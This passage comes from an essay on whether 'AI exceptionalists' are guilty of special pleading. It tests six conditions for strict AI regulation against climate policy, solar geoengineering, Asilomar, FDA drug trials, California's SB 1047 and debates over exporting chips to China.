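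A reader asked Crawford why he would restrict mirror bacteria but not energy use. He replied that climate change "might be, say, a trillion-dollar problem" in a world economy of about $100 trillion, that people can adapt to it, and that cutting energy use would be enormously expensive. This is a reasonable objection to drastic cuts in energy use, but a much weaker one to a carbon tax, which charges for the damage and lets people decide how to reduce it. An exceptionalist who wants AI developers to pay for the risks they impose should also accept a carbon tax on power stations.

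Taleb and his co-authors argue that someone who distrusts climate models should want more caution, because greater uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely. Exceptionalists reason the same way about AI when critics say nobody can predict what it will do. Treating doubtful forecasts as a reason for caution about AI but a reason to relax about the climate would be special pleading, unless the two cases differ in some other relevant way.

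Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example with particles sprayed into the upper atmosphere. Crawford lists it as a possible remedy for warming. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says such methods could cool the planet relatively quickly but have a wide range of unintended consequences. Nobody could get everyone's consent, and a country that lost its rain might never receive compensation. But the particles fall out of the air within a few years, so the effects of a small trial would fade on their own.

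A large programme would be much harder to reverse. If countries had used particles to offset decades of warming and then suddenly stopped, most of that warming would return within years. The six conditions therefore support leaving small experiments fairly free while putting planet-wide use under strict international control. Taleb and his co-authors would be more hostile, since they would rather stop the activity that creates a threat than add a new intervention against it. By that reasoning, halting large AI training runs is safer than building a worldwide system of chip inspections and off switches, which could itself be dangerous.

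### Did exceptionalists choose the conditions to fit AI?

Any list of six conditions will single out very few cases. If each condition held for half of all technologies, independently of the others, only one technology in 64 would meet all six. Someone could therefore keep adding conditions until almost no technology except AI met them.

One way to test for special pleading is to remove conditions and see what else would qualify for strict regulation. Without the condition on private incentives, nuclear weapons and mirror bacteria fit more easily, and few exceptionalists would object. Without the conditions on irreversibility and survivable failures, which are mainly what separate AI from reactors, nuclear power qualifies too. Economists had explained the importance of irreversible choices by 1974, so exceptionalists did not invent the idea for AI. The charge has more force against how exceptionalists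 apply the conditions, because critics dispute whether AI meets those two.

Opponents of earlier technologies would have answered "yes" to most of the questions too. In 1975, biologists met at Asilomar in California because they feared that splicing DNA might produce a dangerous new microbe. In *AI doomers will doom us*, Haldar praises them for restraining themselves without involving the government. But in 1976 the National Institutes of Health turned their recommendations into rules for the research it funded, then relaxed the rules as experiments proved safer than people had feared. Asilomar is therefore a precedent for adopting a narrow restriction and loosening it as the evidence improves. However, biologists could gather that evidence in small, contained experiments, and exceptionalists doubt that this would work for superintelligence.

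One of Crawford's readers mentioned the fear that an atomic bomb would set off a chain reaction and destroy the atmosphere. Physicists calculated whether this could happen and correctly concluded that it couldn't. Crawford pointed out that they got a related calculation wrong, so a later test produced a much larger explosion than expected and killed bystanders. Nobody can yet do even an unreliable calculation of this kind for AI.

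Humanity has survived every feared technology so far, but this is weak evidence about the risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to record one. Past experience is better evidence about the judgement of people who predicted smaller disasters, many of which never happened. A sensible person will initially doubt any new claim that a technology is uniquely dangerous and ask for evidence specific to that technology.

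People also tend to trust their judgement most in their own field. An AI researcher may be sure that drug trials are wasteful and AI tests essential, while a drug official who has watched promising medicines fail believes the reverse. This could explain some exceptionalism, since many exceptionalists know far more about AI than about medicine. But expertise can also help people recognise a real danger, and specialists often resist rules on their own work, as many virologists do. The warning about mirror bacteria is more credible because some of the scientists behind it gave up a goal they had pursued for years. Exceptionalists who don't build AI give up much less when they ask for a halt.

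Haldar also predicts that a body created to stop AI would go on to ban other technologies. The U.S. government's July 2026 policy on gain-of-function research shows how easily a restriction can grow, since a footnote extends its funding ban to the creation of mirror organisms. That extension was justified if the scientists are right, but a less justified one would have been just as easy to add. Legislators can reduce this danger by naming the technology in the law and requiring a new vote to extend the law to any other.

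### The resemblance to the FDA

Some of Scott Alexander's readers think he argues for AI rules in the same way that drug regulators argue for theirs, which he criticizes. In a discussion of California's SB 1047 on Astral Codex Ten, one reader complained that he wanted the state to police AI because it might cause problems, without weighing what the rules might prevent. The reader called this "the exact argument you have against the FDA." The reader also noted that Alexander expected officials to keep the bill's rules up to date, although he had often described regulators who failed to do so.

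Alexander evidently replied that the bill might require one or two extra employees at OpenAI. He compared it to Phase 1 drug trials, which test safety on a small number of people, rather than Phase 3 trials, which test effectiveness on a large number. He wouldn't find a law requiring only Phase 1 trials unreasonable, especially if drugs harmed people other than their users.

This is a good answer for SB 1047. On this account, his main objection to the FDA is the burden of proving that drugs work, and the case for regulating AI rests on harm to others, which does separate AI from most medicines. But the answer doesn't justify a licence or a moratorium, since a halt to training would be far stricter than any drug trial. Anyone who wants either has to argue from the size of the risk, because they can't claim the rule is mild.

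One reader replied that supporters of every regulation promise it will take little work and be well worth it. Another argued that a similar law with a lower threshold, passed two or three years earlier, would probably have stopped Meta from releasing Llama 2, a free model that safety researchers later used in dozens of papers. Critics of the FDA describe the same kind of loss when they talk about drugs that nobody developed. These losses are as hard to measure for models as for medicines, so exceptionalists who count them against the FDA can't ignore them when judging AI regulation.

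### Critics who would sell chips to China

Some opponents of AI safety laws can also be accused of inconsistency. They argue that the laws would help China overtake the United States. In November 2025, Alexander pointed out on Astral Codex Ten that several of them, including Trump's adviser David Sacks, also wanted to loosen controls on exports of American AI chips. If they oppose anything that would shrink the American lead, they should oppose those exports too.

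By his estimate, safety laws would cut a tenfold lead in computing power to about 9.8-fold, a much smaller loss than chip exports would cause. The Institute for Progress projected that in 2026 the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China if nobody smuggled chips, or ten times as much if smuggling continued. Selling China the chips then under discussion would cut that to about twice as much. The two estimates aren't strictly comparable, because his concerns the size of training runs and the institute's concerns chips added in a year. Even so, the exports would reduce a tenfold lead by about forty times as much as the laws would.

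Supporters of chip exports to China say that Chinese companies will be slower to develop their own chips if they can buy American ones. If that were true, exports might preserve America's lead in the long run, and it would be consistent to support them while opposing safety laws. Alexander doubts it, because China's government wants to be self-sufficient in chips and can fund its own industry while buying American ones. The supporters have the weaker case, but they aren't guilty of special pleading, because the disagreement is about facts.

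Another, less consistent defence of exports is that a shortage of chips only teaches Chinese engineers to use them more efficiently. Alexander asks people who say this whether the United States should then pass very strict safety laws to teach its own engineers the same lesson. He says they then drop the argument. He shows that these people are inconsistent, but his objection doesn't apply to those who oppose AI laws because they fear regulatory capture or doubt the danger, since they never relied on competition with China.
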